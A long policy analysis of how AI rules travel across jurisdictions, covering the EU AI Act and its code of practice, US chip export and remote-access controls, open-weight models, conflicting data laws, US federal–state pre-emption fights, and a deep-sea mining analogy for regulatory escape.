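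The EU market is large enough for its rules to spread abroad. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's economic output, and the main American developers have chosen to stay in its market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that rules are more likely to spread when a few multinational firms dominate an industry, because they can all adopt a rule without any firm putting itself at a disadvantage to the others. Google and Facebook, for example, applied an EU code on hate speech worldwide.

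Enforcement is less certain. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's yearly turnover, and Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. But Amazon's competitors mostly have their European headquarters in Ireland, and a civil liberties group reported that year that 98% of the major cases referred to the Irish regulator remained unresolved. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, the European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models directly, so these cases don't have to go through a national regulator.

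The EU's duties for the most capable models are stricter than US federal law, which has no compulsory equivalent. China's registration requirement for public-facing models is stricter in one respect. But companies already often make separate products for China, so Chinese rules are less likely to spread through the market.

Most customers in Europe will remain under EU law, because people are unlikely to move abroad for a better chatbot. Some businesses, however, could move part of their work. A developer gains little by moving its training to another continent, because the EU AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them.

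### Can a developer sell Europe a different model?

Whether a developer can cheaply make a separate version for Europe matters most, and the answer varies from one duty to the next. Siegmann and Anderljung divided the company's choice into two steps. It first decides whether European sales are worth the cost of compliance. If it stays, it has already paid to develop a compliant version, and it will sell that version everywhere when:

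*cost of complying elsewhere + profit lost elsewhere < cost of keeping a second version*

The cost of making a second version for one market depends on how early in development the two versions must split. Tesla split its versions late, using a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe, as rules on driver assistance there required, while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule about training data would force a developer to split much earlier, perhaps by training a second model from the beginning. Frontier training runs have become so expensive that few companies would do this for one region.

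| Duty | What a developer would have to do differently in Europe | Cost of a second version |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Add a notice for European users | Very low |
| Turn off a feature | Change a setting according to location | Low |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Nothing, since anyone can read a published summary | None to save |
| Respect copyright in training data | Train a separate model on different data | Very high |
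| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Nothing, if the same model is sold everywhere | None to save |
| Protect the trained parameters from theft | Guard one copy and neglect an identical one | Pointless |

The duties that matter most for safety are the hardest to confine to Europe. Once a developer has tested a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, the result holds in every country. But the developer could respond to that result by adding a filter only for European users, because it can easily identify a customer's location.

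A developer can also stay out of the European market, or sell a model there later than elsewhere. The Act gives the EU much less influence over a model that never reaches its market. The Act's preamble excludes some models used only for internal work, provided that the work is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could use its most capable model for research for months before a sale in Europe triggered any European duties.

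### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act can apply to companies with no office in the EU. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* explains that British firms are covered if they sell AI systems in the EU or use AI whose outputs affect people there. Developers of general-purpose models come under the Act when they put a model on the EU market, and those based elsewhere must generally appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

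All such developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and most must also document their models. If a model could pose "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for misuse, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and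 smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters had reported it would in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the code and said the code set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. No Chinese developer appears on the list.

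Refusing the code does not exempt a company from the Act. The Commission's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that more than 30 companies received questions because they had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. These companies may not have broken the law, since older models have a transition period, but the requests show that a foreign developer can sell in Europe for some time before officials learn much about its compliance.

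A separate EU code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. About 190 organisations, this time including Meta, had signed it by August 2026, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The leading Chinese model developers again did not sign. Meta's different decisions fit the economics of forking, because a company can add labels without retraining a model, but Meta may have had other reasons.

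### Late, limited or missing in Europe

Developers have repeatedly treated Europe as a separate market. Google released its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back several AI features in Europe, and they reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch.

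Meta went further with some of its open-weight models. Under its licences for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, and later for Llama 4, people living in the EU and companies based there had no right to use the models, though Europeans could still use finished products that contained them. Meta only had to change a paragraph in the licence to do this, but a licence cannot physically stop someone in the EU from obtaining a copy.

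These cases are weaker evidence against the AI Act than they appear. Google's delay involved data protection, Apple blamed EU competition law, and Meta was in a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply when the companies made their announcements. The cases do show that developers can cheaply treat Europe as a separate market, and that they usually return once they deal with the regulator's objections.

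A single dispute can raise standards abroad on one point but not on another. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it about a month later. In the meantime, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training, but it offered the form for objecting to the use of personal data in training only to people in the EU.

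### The 2022 prediction

When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote their report, the draft AI Act contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. They thought there might still be a Brussels effect for such models because lawmakers could add duties, business customers could demand compliance in contracts, or developers might want a reputation for safety. They also expected the effect to depend on whether compliance required changes to the underlying model. They were more confident that there would be a Brussels effect for medical devices and some software for managing workers.

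They were right that legislators might add duties for general-purpose models, and most large American developers agreed to a common European code. It is harder to show that the code changed what these companies do elsewhere. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety and security work matched the code. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Act's duties for their models began, so the code may reflect their existing practices as much as it changed them.

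The report also predicted that some foreign governments would copy the EU, but that the US federal government probably would not. Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on AI used for high-impact decisions and on very large models. The United States still has no federal equivalent. The report's 2022 predictions about laws have held up fairly well, but its claim about company behaviour is still difficult to test.

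### Does trade raise standards or lower them?

The political scientist David Vogel described a similar pattern before Bradford, in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He called it the "California effect", after California, whose limits on car exhaust were stricter than the US national ones. German carmakers that sold in California already had to build cleaner cars, so they had less to fear from strict rules at home than French and Italian competitors did. Their support helped Germany press for tighter European limits. Trade raised standards because the companies with the most to gain from a strict rule were also powerful at home.

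The opposite pattern, a race to the bottom, occurs when governments weaken rules to attract business. Shipowners can register vessels in countries with low taxes and few requirements, and most of the world's merchant tonnage now sails under a foreign flag. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati studied labour standards in 135 countries over 18 years and found that when standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the text of laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

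Both patterns can occur because they concern different kinds of rules. Vogel's carmakers could not avoid California's exhaust limits by moving a factory, since the limits applied to every new car sold there. A labour law applies where people work, so a company can avoid it by moving the work elsewhere. Rules for AI models sold in Europe are like the exhaust limits. Rules on how developers train models or use unreleased ones are more like labour laws, because a government that wants to attract data centres can offer to relax them.

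This difference limits what one market can do about frontier AI. Europe can demand evidence about a model that its citizens use, but it has less influence over a training run in Texas that never leads to a European product. The EU also faces competitive pressure and has already postponed some of the Act's other duties. American developers have not always behaved like Vogel's carmakers. Several support some regulation at home, but Meta has opposed the European approach.

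### The companies that make the chips

The United States can reach developers through their suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI hardware with the equipment that nuclear exporters agree to control. Each of those nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need.

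Belfield proposed allowing countries access to advanced chips only if they regulate their developers, an approach that could also support a treaty. His argument assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power and that developers will not learn to spread training over many small sites.

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* described. American law normally also covers foreign products with at least 25% American content, or 10% if they are going to certain sanctioned countries. The 2024 rules removed this minimum for some chipmaking equipment.

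The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concluded that the 2024 version applied to "virtually every piece" of chipmaking equipment in the world, because it also covered foreign machines containing an American chip. Some of the new controls exempted companies in allied countries. The Netherlands and Japan control their own exports of chipmaking machines, so the United States depends partly on their cooperation.

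The US government has also offered to relax its chip export controls in return for money. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell certain weaker chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. That December he said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that export control law forbids charging for licences. The arrangement also weakened the security argument for the controls, since paying the government does not make a chip less useful to a rival's army.

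In September 2025 the Commerce Department introduced another control, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned by half or more. It then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A developer planning several years ahead cannot rely on such a rule staying in force, and neither can a foreign government that wants to build an agreement on it.

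### The rule on renting chips

Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. American officials had advised that export law did not cover computing power provided as a service, because nobody shipped a chip to the customer. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to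 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

For a frontier developer, 750 H100s is a small number. Running at about 40% of their maximum speed, they would take around 13 months to perform 10^25 calculations, the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for modest projects, but not enough from any one operator's linked data centres to train a competitive frontier model quickly.

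The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explained that a data centre may need permission if it later starts serving a restricted customer above the limit. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. A refusal to answer is a warning sign that suppliers must resolve.

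Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because American officials see a higher risk that someone will divert them. Some American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The exemption makes American ownership a reason for trust, even though renting from an American-owned data centre in Malaysia is as easy as renting from a Malaysian-owned one.

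The rule's legal basis may not survive a challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. The department also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, a sign of disagreement within the government. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026).

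China can also restrict exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and that a suspension of the country's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was close to expiring. China dominates the supply of several such minerals, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics. The two governments have a reason to negotiate because each can cut off supplies the other needs, but they may bargain over trade and leave out AI safety.

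### What private ownership changes

Private ownership makes chip suppliers easier to control from abroad. ASML and TSMC need American technology and customers, and they cannot retaliate against an American order with tariffs. If foreign governments ran these businesses, Washington would have to bargain with them over every shipment. Companies also keep sales records and have reason to fear penalties. In 1987, after a Toshiba subsidiary had sold restricted machinery to the Soviet Union, the US Senate voted to bar Toshiba's products for at least two years. The company's chairman and president resigned within hours, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

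The same commercial interests can weaken the controls. Nvidia responded to the restrictions of 2022 and 2023 by designing chips for China that stayed just within the limits. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, then helped persuade the Trump administration to reverse a ban on sales to China, according to Observer. Customers headquartered in China still provided $7.9 billion, about 8% of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. If the government took 25% of such sales, it would receive nearly $2 billion every three months, which would give officials a financial reason to keep allowing the sales.

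Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* reported Huang's argument that the restrictions would strengthen Chinese competitors. The argument served Nvidia's interests, but it has some merit. Chinese developers that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money and experience. However, the Chinese state was financing its chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and it would probably have continued even if Nvidia had kept full access to the Chinese market. State-backed manufacturers can also accept losses that private investors would not.

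A supplier may not know, or want to know, where its chips end up. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, of helping restricted chips reach China, but the allegations remain unproven. Jensen Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with an executive connected to Megaspeed. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Nvidia then created an export control committee to oversee its compliance staff. Such a committee can improve checks on customers, but it answers to a company that profits from selling more chips.

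### Open-weight models

Open-weight models offer a way round both market rules and chip controls. A regulator can fine the developer or make websites remove the files, but users keep the copies they already have. Chip controls can delay the training of the next model, but they do little to stop people from using one that already exists.

European law covers open-weight models. Developers that publish a model under a suitable open licence can avoid some documentation duties, but Arab48 noted that the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. Commission guidelines generally treat a company as a new provider if it retrains someone else's model using more than a third of the original computing power. Ordinary adaptation takes far less, so most businesses that adjust a downloaded model do not take on the original developer's duties.

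The best figures on how far open-weight models lag and how much they are used are about a year old. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the most capable models overall. By late 2025, open-weight models processed about a third of the text at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Its customers tend to be programmers who switch models easily, so that share is probably higher than in most offices. But the figure leaves out open-weight models that companies run on their own machines.

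More recent examples suggest that cost and fear of losing access are both increasing demand. Huxiu reported that Siemens was adding Alibaba's Qwen models to its industrial software, and that two start-ups, Lindy and the Estonian company Floxy, had cut their costs by more than 90% after moving to DeepSeek's models. The American restriction on Fable 5 in mid-2026 gave European companies another reason to choose models that no foreign government could switch off. These are individual cases, and Huxiu gave no figure for the whole European market.

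The lag between closed and open-weight models matters as much as the number of users. If it is still about three months, a rule that only closed developers follow would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by roughly that long. But that average comes from general tests, and an open-weight model could be much further behind, or ahead, in a specific area such as cyberattacks. A short delay can still be useful if companies use it to fix the weaknesses that the first model finds.

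Regulators also have some influence over the largest open-weight models, even though anyone can download them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and in its original form does not fit in the memory of a standard server with eight H100s. Many businesses therefore rent such models from a cloud company, which regulators can find and penalize. Smaller versions can run on a laptop, so regulators would have to find the individual users.

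## What happens when several legal systems claim the same company?

DeepSeek trains its models in China under Chinese law. European privacy law also applied once Europeans began using its chatbot, though the company told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not cover it. In January 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores because DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China. Neither regulator had any power in China, so both targeted what the company or its distributors did in Europe.

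Scholars call this legal pluralism, when several legal or rule-making orders claim authority over the same conduct. Merry's *Legal Pluralism* (1988) traced the idea to research on colonies, where a European power had imposed its courts on people who already had their own law. It drew on a 1986 essay by John Griffiths, who distinguished two situations. In the first, a state applies different laws to different groups, as colonial governments often did with family law. In the second, people follow rules from sources that do not belong to any single system. Griffiths criticised "legal centralism", the belief that only the state makes law.

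Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, went further in a 1997 chapter of *Global Law Without a State*. He argued that worldwide industries produce their own law through standard contracts, arbitration and companies' internal rules, with little help from legislatures. The American scholar Paul Schiff Berman was more interested in how to manage overlapping legal authorities. He thought conflicts between them were unavoidable and sometimes useful, and he preferred procedures that help them defer to one another, rather than a single rule for everyone.

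Critics have asked what "law" still means if it covers so much. *A Non‐Essentialist Version of Legal Pluralism* holds that legal pluralism lacks a sound foundation until scholars answer that question, and Merry acknowledged the risk of counting every form of social control as a legal system. On a broad definition, Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance is a kind of law. But Merry also thought the state remained the ultimate source of coercive power in industrial societies, and the Pentagon's reaction to the ban fits her view.

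A frontier developer is subject to overlapping rules from different countries, from different levels of government within one country, and from private bodies. If two countries make incompatible demands, no court has authority over both unless they have agreed to one. In a federal country, the constitution determines whether national or state law prevails. If a private rule, such as a cloud company's terms of service, conflicts with public law, a court will apply public law, but most users encounter the private rule first and never go to court.

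### One model in three markets

Suppose an American developer sells the same model in the EU, China and several US states. The sales in China are hypothetical, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in mainland China.

| Matter | What the legal systems require | Effect | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious safety incident | California: a report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York, from 2027: 72 hours. EU code of practice: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties add up | Report to everyone by the shortest deadline |
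| Political content | China: block content that could undermine state power. EU and US: no such duty | Duties differ by market | Add a filter in China only |
| Users' ages | Some US states: check ages. Some also limit the personal data a company may collect or keep | Duties partly conflict | Check ages and keep as little data as possible |
| Data that foreign police want | US: hand over data the company controls, wherever it is. EU: a foreign order is normally not enough. China: no transfer of data stored there without official approval | Duties conflict | Challenge the order, store data separately or break one of the laws |

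Most duties on frontier developers, such as incident reporting, take staff time and may require different forms in different places, but a company that meets the strictest rule has usually met the others. When content rules conflict, a developer can sell a different version in each market, though European and American users might object to the company censoring any version for the Chinese government.

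A true conflict arises when two governments make incompatible demands about the same thing and the company cannot divide it to satisfy both. The company then tends to obey whichever government can hurt it more. For an American company, this is usually the US government, which has authority over its headquarters, managers and bank accounts. A foreign government's leverage is mostly over the company's local sales.

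### The emails in Dublin

The best-documented conflict of this kind concerns data. In December 2013, a US judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the emails on a server in Dublin and refused to produce them, arguing that a US warrant did not apply in Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control wherever they store it.

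Two months later, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply. Under Article 48, a foreign court order is normally enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, although the regulation allows some data transfers on other grounds. A provider that receives an American order may therefore have to break either American or European law.

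The CLOUD Act lets the US government make agreements under which each country's police can seek data directly from the other's providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU began talks in 2019 but had not concluded one by late 2025. Without an agreement, a company can ask an American judge to take European law into account, but the judge does not have to give it priority. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the US government without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

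A related dispute over American surveillance ended with concessions from governments. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing its transfers and gave it five months to stop. Before the deadline, the European Commission approved a third arrangement, which let Meta keep sending the data. The approval came after President Biden had limited surveillance by executive order and set up a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The arrangement depends partly on that order, which a later president could revoke.

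AI developers have already faced a version of this problem. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. But in May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* might need them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, but obeyed while it appealed. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

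### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements limit what a government may demand from foreign software companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, protects source code, the instructions that programmers write. No member may require access to source code owned by a company from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Companies wanted such clauses because they feared that governments, especially China's, would pass their code to local competitors.

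The agreement makes an exception for a regulator or court that needs the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, as long as the regulator or court protects the code from disclosure. An agency could therefore demand a developer's code after a serious incident, but a rule requiring every foreign developer to hand over its training code before selling a model would be much harder to defend. The agreement's digital trade rules also do not apply to government procurement, so a ministry that buys a model can ask for any terms the seller will accept.

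It is unclear whether the clause protects a model's parameters. They may not be source code, because the training process sets them and nobody writes them. A developer could argue that the parameters and the code together express an algorithm. No publicly known trade ruling has settled the question. Many safety tests don't run into the clause, because a tester can put thousands of questions to a model without seeing any code. The clause matters more for an inspector who wants to know how a developer trained a model, or whether someone has hidden a harmful behaviour in it.

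Whether a trade agreement protects a developer's source code depends on who owns the software and which agreements the owner's country has signed. The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask for source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model. American developers cannot invoke a source-code clause in response because the EU and the United States have no trade agreement that contains one. A British-owned developer could, but the EU-UK agreement has exceptions, including one for online public safety. In October 2023 the US government stopped supporting such clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that it needed room to regulate technology. The text that negotiators released in July 2024 left them out, though older agreements still contain them.

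### The federal government against the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can write a federal rule as a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or as a floor, which lets them require more. Since 2025 the White House, Congress and the states have fought over whether federal law should replace state AI laws, and whether it should set a ceiling or a floor.

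Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2025 that states should lose federal money if they enforced AI laws during the next ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for Senator Blackburn's motion to delete the proposal, according to Butler (2025) in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that opposes broad pre-emption. Republicans tried again to pre-empt state AI laws through another unrelated bill and failed, and by March 2026 they hoped to add pre-emption to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

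President Trump meanwhile tried to act without a statute. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the task force existed by January, but that several of the order's other measures had stalled by May, including the Commerce Department's list of offending laws. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's when they conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state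 laws.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before a court could rule on it. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a milder law based on notices to the public. The lawsuits probably added pressure, but the governor had already asked for changes when he signed the original act two years earlier.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that states would keep their general laws against fraud and their control over where to put data centres and their own purchases of AI, but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". This would weaken state rules on frontier AI the most, since testing, security and safety plans all concern how a company builds a model. The line between development and use would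 also be hard to draw. In *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Associated Press, 2026), a law professor said that such a federal law could remove parts of Texas's AI law and leave the rest in force.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The later, narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

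The November elections changed the negotiations over the bill by giving Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is now rewriting the bill as a floor, so that it overrides only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. To enact a law, Democrats will still usually need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. States are likely to keep most of their authority in the meantime, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

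A federal floor would not end the litigation. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits, a court would have to decide whether the state's law was stronger or weaker. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by telling courts to compare the laws one duty at a time.

A treaty could also shift power from the states to the federal government. In a 1920 case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that Congress can carry out a treaty through a law that overrides state law, even on a subject it might otherwise lack the power to regulate. An AI treaty with weak duties might therefore displace stronger state laws unless Congress wrote the implementing statute as a minimum standard that states could exceed.

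If the federal government took over a frontier developer, California's safety rules would probably stop applying to it, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations without clear permission from Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, because the law treated the federal government worse than other employers.

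### A mining company with two legal homes

Seabed mining shows what can happen when a company under an international regime turns to a state outside it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of mankind. A private company needs a member state's sponsorship to get an exploration contract from the International Seabed Authority. The Metals Company, based in Canada, has one subsidiary sponsored by Nauru and another by Tonga. The subsidiaries got their contracts in 2011 and 2012, each for about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*.

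Small sponsors worried about paying for a company's mistakes, so the authority asked the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsors were responsible for. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the chamber answered that a sponsor's "responsibility to ensure" compliance requires due diligence but does not require the sponsor to guarantee the result. Sponsors also have some direct duties, such as taking precautions against serious environmental damage and helping the authority supervise the company.

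ITLOS's summary, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), sets out the duties and liability of sponsoring states. A sponsor must have enforceable laws and administrative measures, because a contract with the company is not enough. Its environmental rules must be at least as strict as the authority's. Rich and poor states have the same duties unless the rules specifically provide otherwise, which gives companies less reason to look for a lenient sponsor. But a state that has met its duties is not liable for damage the company causes, even if the company cannot pay for it. The chamber suggested a trust fund for such losses. A similar rule for AI would leave victims without full compensation if a carefully supervised developer caused more harm than it could pay for.

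The United States never joined the convention. It has its own seabed mining law, passed in 1980, which treats mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. The Seabed Authority had been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014 but had not finished them, and The Metals Company turned to the United States.

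Only US citizens and companies can obtain an American permit, so the company began applying through a US subsidiary in 2025. In January 2026, the day after the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) combined exploration and mining applications into one process, the subsidiary filed a new application that increased the proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) noted that parts of the larger area overlap with those its sister companies hold under international contracts. The corporate group was therefore seeking American permission to mine places where the Seabed Authority already allowed it to explore.

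The authority began an inquiry into whether the two sponsored companies had broken their contracts, and the companies took the matter to the tribunal. On 18 July 2026 the seabed chamber ordered the authority to follow due process while the case continued, in the first contentious proceedings brought before the chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). In *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), the parent company, The Metals Company, said the orders vindicated its subsidiaries' rights. Greenpeace, which opposes the mining, pointed out that the chamber had neither decided whether the authority violated those rights nor ordered it to extend a contract.

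Two days later the authority extended the Nauru-sponsored company's contract for five years anyway, the regional news agency PINA reported. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that the authority had found the subsidiary met all the renewal criteria. The same meeting again failed to finish the mining rules. Members did unanimously reaffirm the authority's exclusive mandate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), and discussed asking the tribunal about the legal effects of mining outside the convention.

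The company's American route is not yet secure either. Conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September over its handling of an exploration application, complaining that the public could not see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expected a decision on its main application by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Even with the permit, it will depend on suppliers and customers in countries that belong to the convention. Allseas, the Swiss-Dutch company that has agreed to provide its mining technology, could face legal trouble at home.

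The international rules bound the sponsored subsidiaries, but they did not stop the parent from setting up a different company under a different law. A rule on training runs that bound only the developer named in a licence would have the same weakness. To avoid it, the rule would also need to cover companies under common control with the developer, and suppliers such as cloud providers. Even then, it could do little if the country where most frontier developers are based were outside the agreement.

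### Experiment, delay and escape

Supporters of overlapping authority point to what states have done while Congress has not acted. At a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". He thought even a three-year freeze on state laws was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The laboratory comparison is weaker for frontier AI because a developer that follows California's rules everywhere leaves researchers no group without those rules to compare against. They may learn whether companies can operate under a rule, but not whether it made anyone safer.

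Resilience is a stronger argument for overlapping legal systems. Colorado's retreat left California's law in place, and a failed bill in Congress does not leave the whole country without rules. Separate courts can also check a government that pressures a company. One court did so for Anthropic, even though another upheld part of the Pentagon's case.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said in the same debate that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, and that some might leave a state as a result. This is a fair objection to having fifty definitions of an AI product, but a weaker one to safety duties for frontier developers, because those duties mostly apply to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. These companies would spend very little on a second incident report compared with a training run.

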